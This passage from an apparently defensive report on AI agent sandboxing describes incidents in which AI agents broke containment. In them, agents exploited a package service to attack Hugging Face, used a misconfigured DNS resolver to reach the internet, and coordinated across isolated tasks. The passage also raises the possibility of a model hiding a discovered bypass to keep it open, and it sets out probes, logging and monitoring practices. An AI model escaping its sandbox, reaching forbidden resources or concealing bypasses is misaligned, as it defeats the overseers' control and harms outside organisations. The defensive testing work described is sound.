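Anthropic added a classifier to its own evaluations that blocks apparent sandbox escape attempts before the tool call runs. It reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used inside the sandbox.

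#### A tested sandbox with an untested service

The July attack on Hugging Face had a different cause. OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026), published on July 21, described an environment whose only network access was to an internal service for installing software packages. The company had tested and validated the sandbox, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). But the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, which was connected to the internet.

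A test that tried only direct connections would have passed. The test plan has to cover every service the sandbox can reach, and everything those services can reach in turn. Even then, a standard set of probes doesn't find unknown flaws. Arranging the network so that one compromised service doesn't expose the rest of the network is more dependable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this change. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines, behind independent network limits at the sandbox and the computing cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain reachable.

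The incident also supports Anthropic's advice about impossible tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

### Continual testing at OpenAI

After OpenAI repaired its environment, a research model used a misconfigured DNS resolver to gain limited internet access on September 20, 凤凰网 reports from the company's November account. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. AWS also left DNS open in its agent sandbox. Testers can detect this weakness, even when web connections are correctly blocked, by looking up a name in a domain they own from inside the sandbox and checking whether the query reaches that domain's server.

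OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. It groups their findings under three headings: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. The last corresponds to the message board from the summer, and an ordinary test that runs one agent at a time would miss it. Testing for it requires two isolated agents and a harmless marker that one tries to leave for the other.

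OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, includes sandboxing in a defence that runs from research to release. According to 凤凰网's summary, the strongest models keep attacking the containment, and OpenAI doesn't claim its barriers will hold against more capable models. Frontier training is now done without a live internet connection.

A strong model that continually attacks the controls imitates an adaptive attacker better than a fixed list of test cases does, and it also catches faults that configuration changes introduce between audits. But the model may miss a way around the controls that a different model would find, or it could find one and not report it in order to keep it open. Outside testers and simple automated probes are useful because they don't share those weaknesses.

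### Decision logs

A log of decisions lets a team investigate a failure that its tests missed. For each tool call, the harness should record:

- the time, the session, and the user on whose behalf the agent acted
- the call as the model wrote it, and the canonical form that the harness checked
- the rule that decided the matter, with the version of the rules in force
- the verdict, and whether it came from a rule, a person or a reviewing model
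- whether the action ran in the sandbox
- the result, including any connection that the proxy refused

The log needs both forms of the call, because a difference between them may be the fault. It also needs the rule's version, because an investigator may read the log months after someone changed the rule. The harness should remove keys and passwords before it saves an entry. It should also send the log to a place that the agent can't write to, so that a compromised agent can't erase the evidence.

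Stored records were very valuable in the summer's incidents. Anthropic found the cases in its first disclosure by reading its own transcripts. It managed to contact two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others of similar severity.

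The search can still miss things, since its first stage discarded 98% of the transcripts based on fairly simple signs. Hacking evaluations are also difficult to monitor. Irregular points out that logs from these evaluations are full of suspicious activity by design, so most detectors flag actions that the exercise permits. A monitor needs to know the scope of each exercise, which is another reason to write that scope down precisely.

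Logs help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity, even if they are still investigating.

### Retesting after updates

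A test result applies to one combination of software, settings and model. Claude Code's change to typed commands in version 2.1.260 shows that an update can change what a test means. The team should therefore rerun every test case after an update to the harness, the sandbox software, the operating system or the rules, and add a case for every failure it fixes.

Sandbox software doesn't always update automatically. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products on their exposure to the host, past flaws, patch speed and the random testing of their underlying software. The main difference for the people who run them is each product's policy on pinning, which means staying on a fixed version of the underlying software. Even if that software's developer fixes a flaw quickly, a product that pins an older version may remain exposed. A tester should record which version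 of the underlying software is running, because the product's own version number may not show it.

A new model is also a reason to retest, even if nothing else has changed. In Escape's study, the ninth container held against Opus 5 but not against Opus 5.5.

Changes outside the company also matter. Irregular had checked that its fictional company name didn't belong to a real company, but it missed a little-known domain, and anyone can register a new domain later. It now recommends checking such names again before each run. The quickest probes take seconds, so a harness can run them at the start of every unattended session. It can try to access one forbidden file, open one forbidden connection and look up one forbidden name, and block the session if any attempt succeeds.
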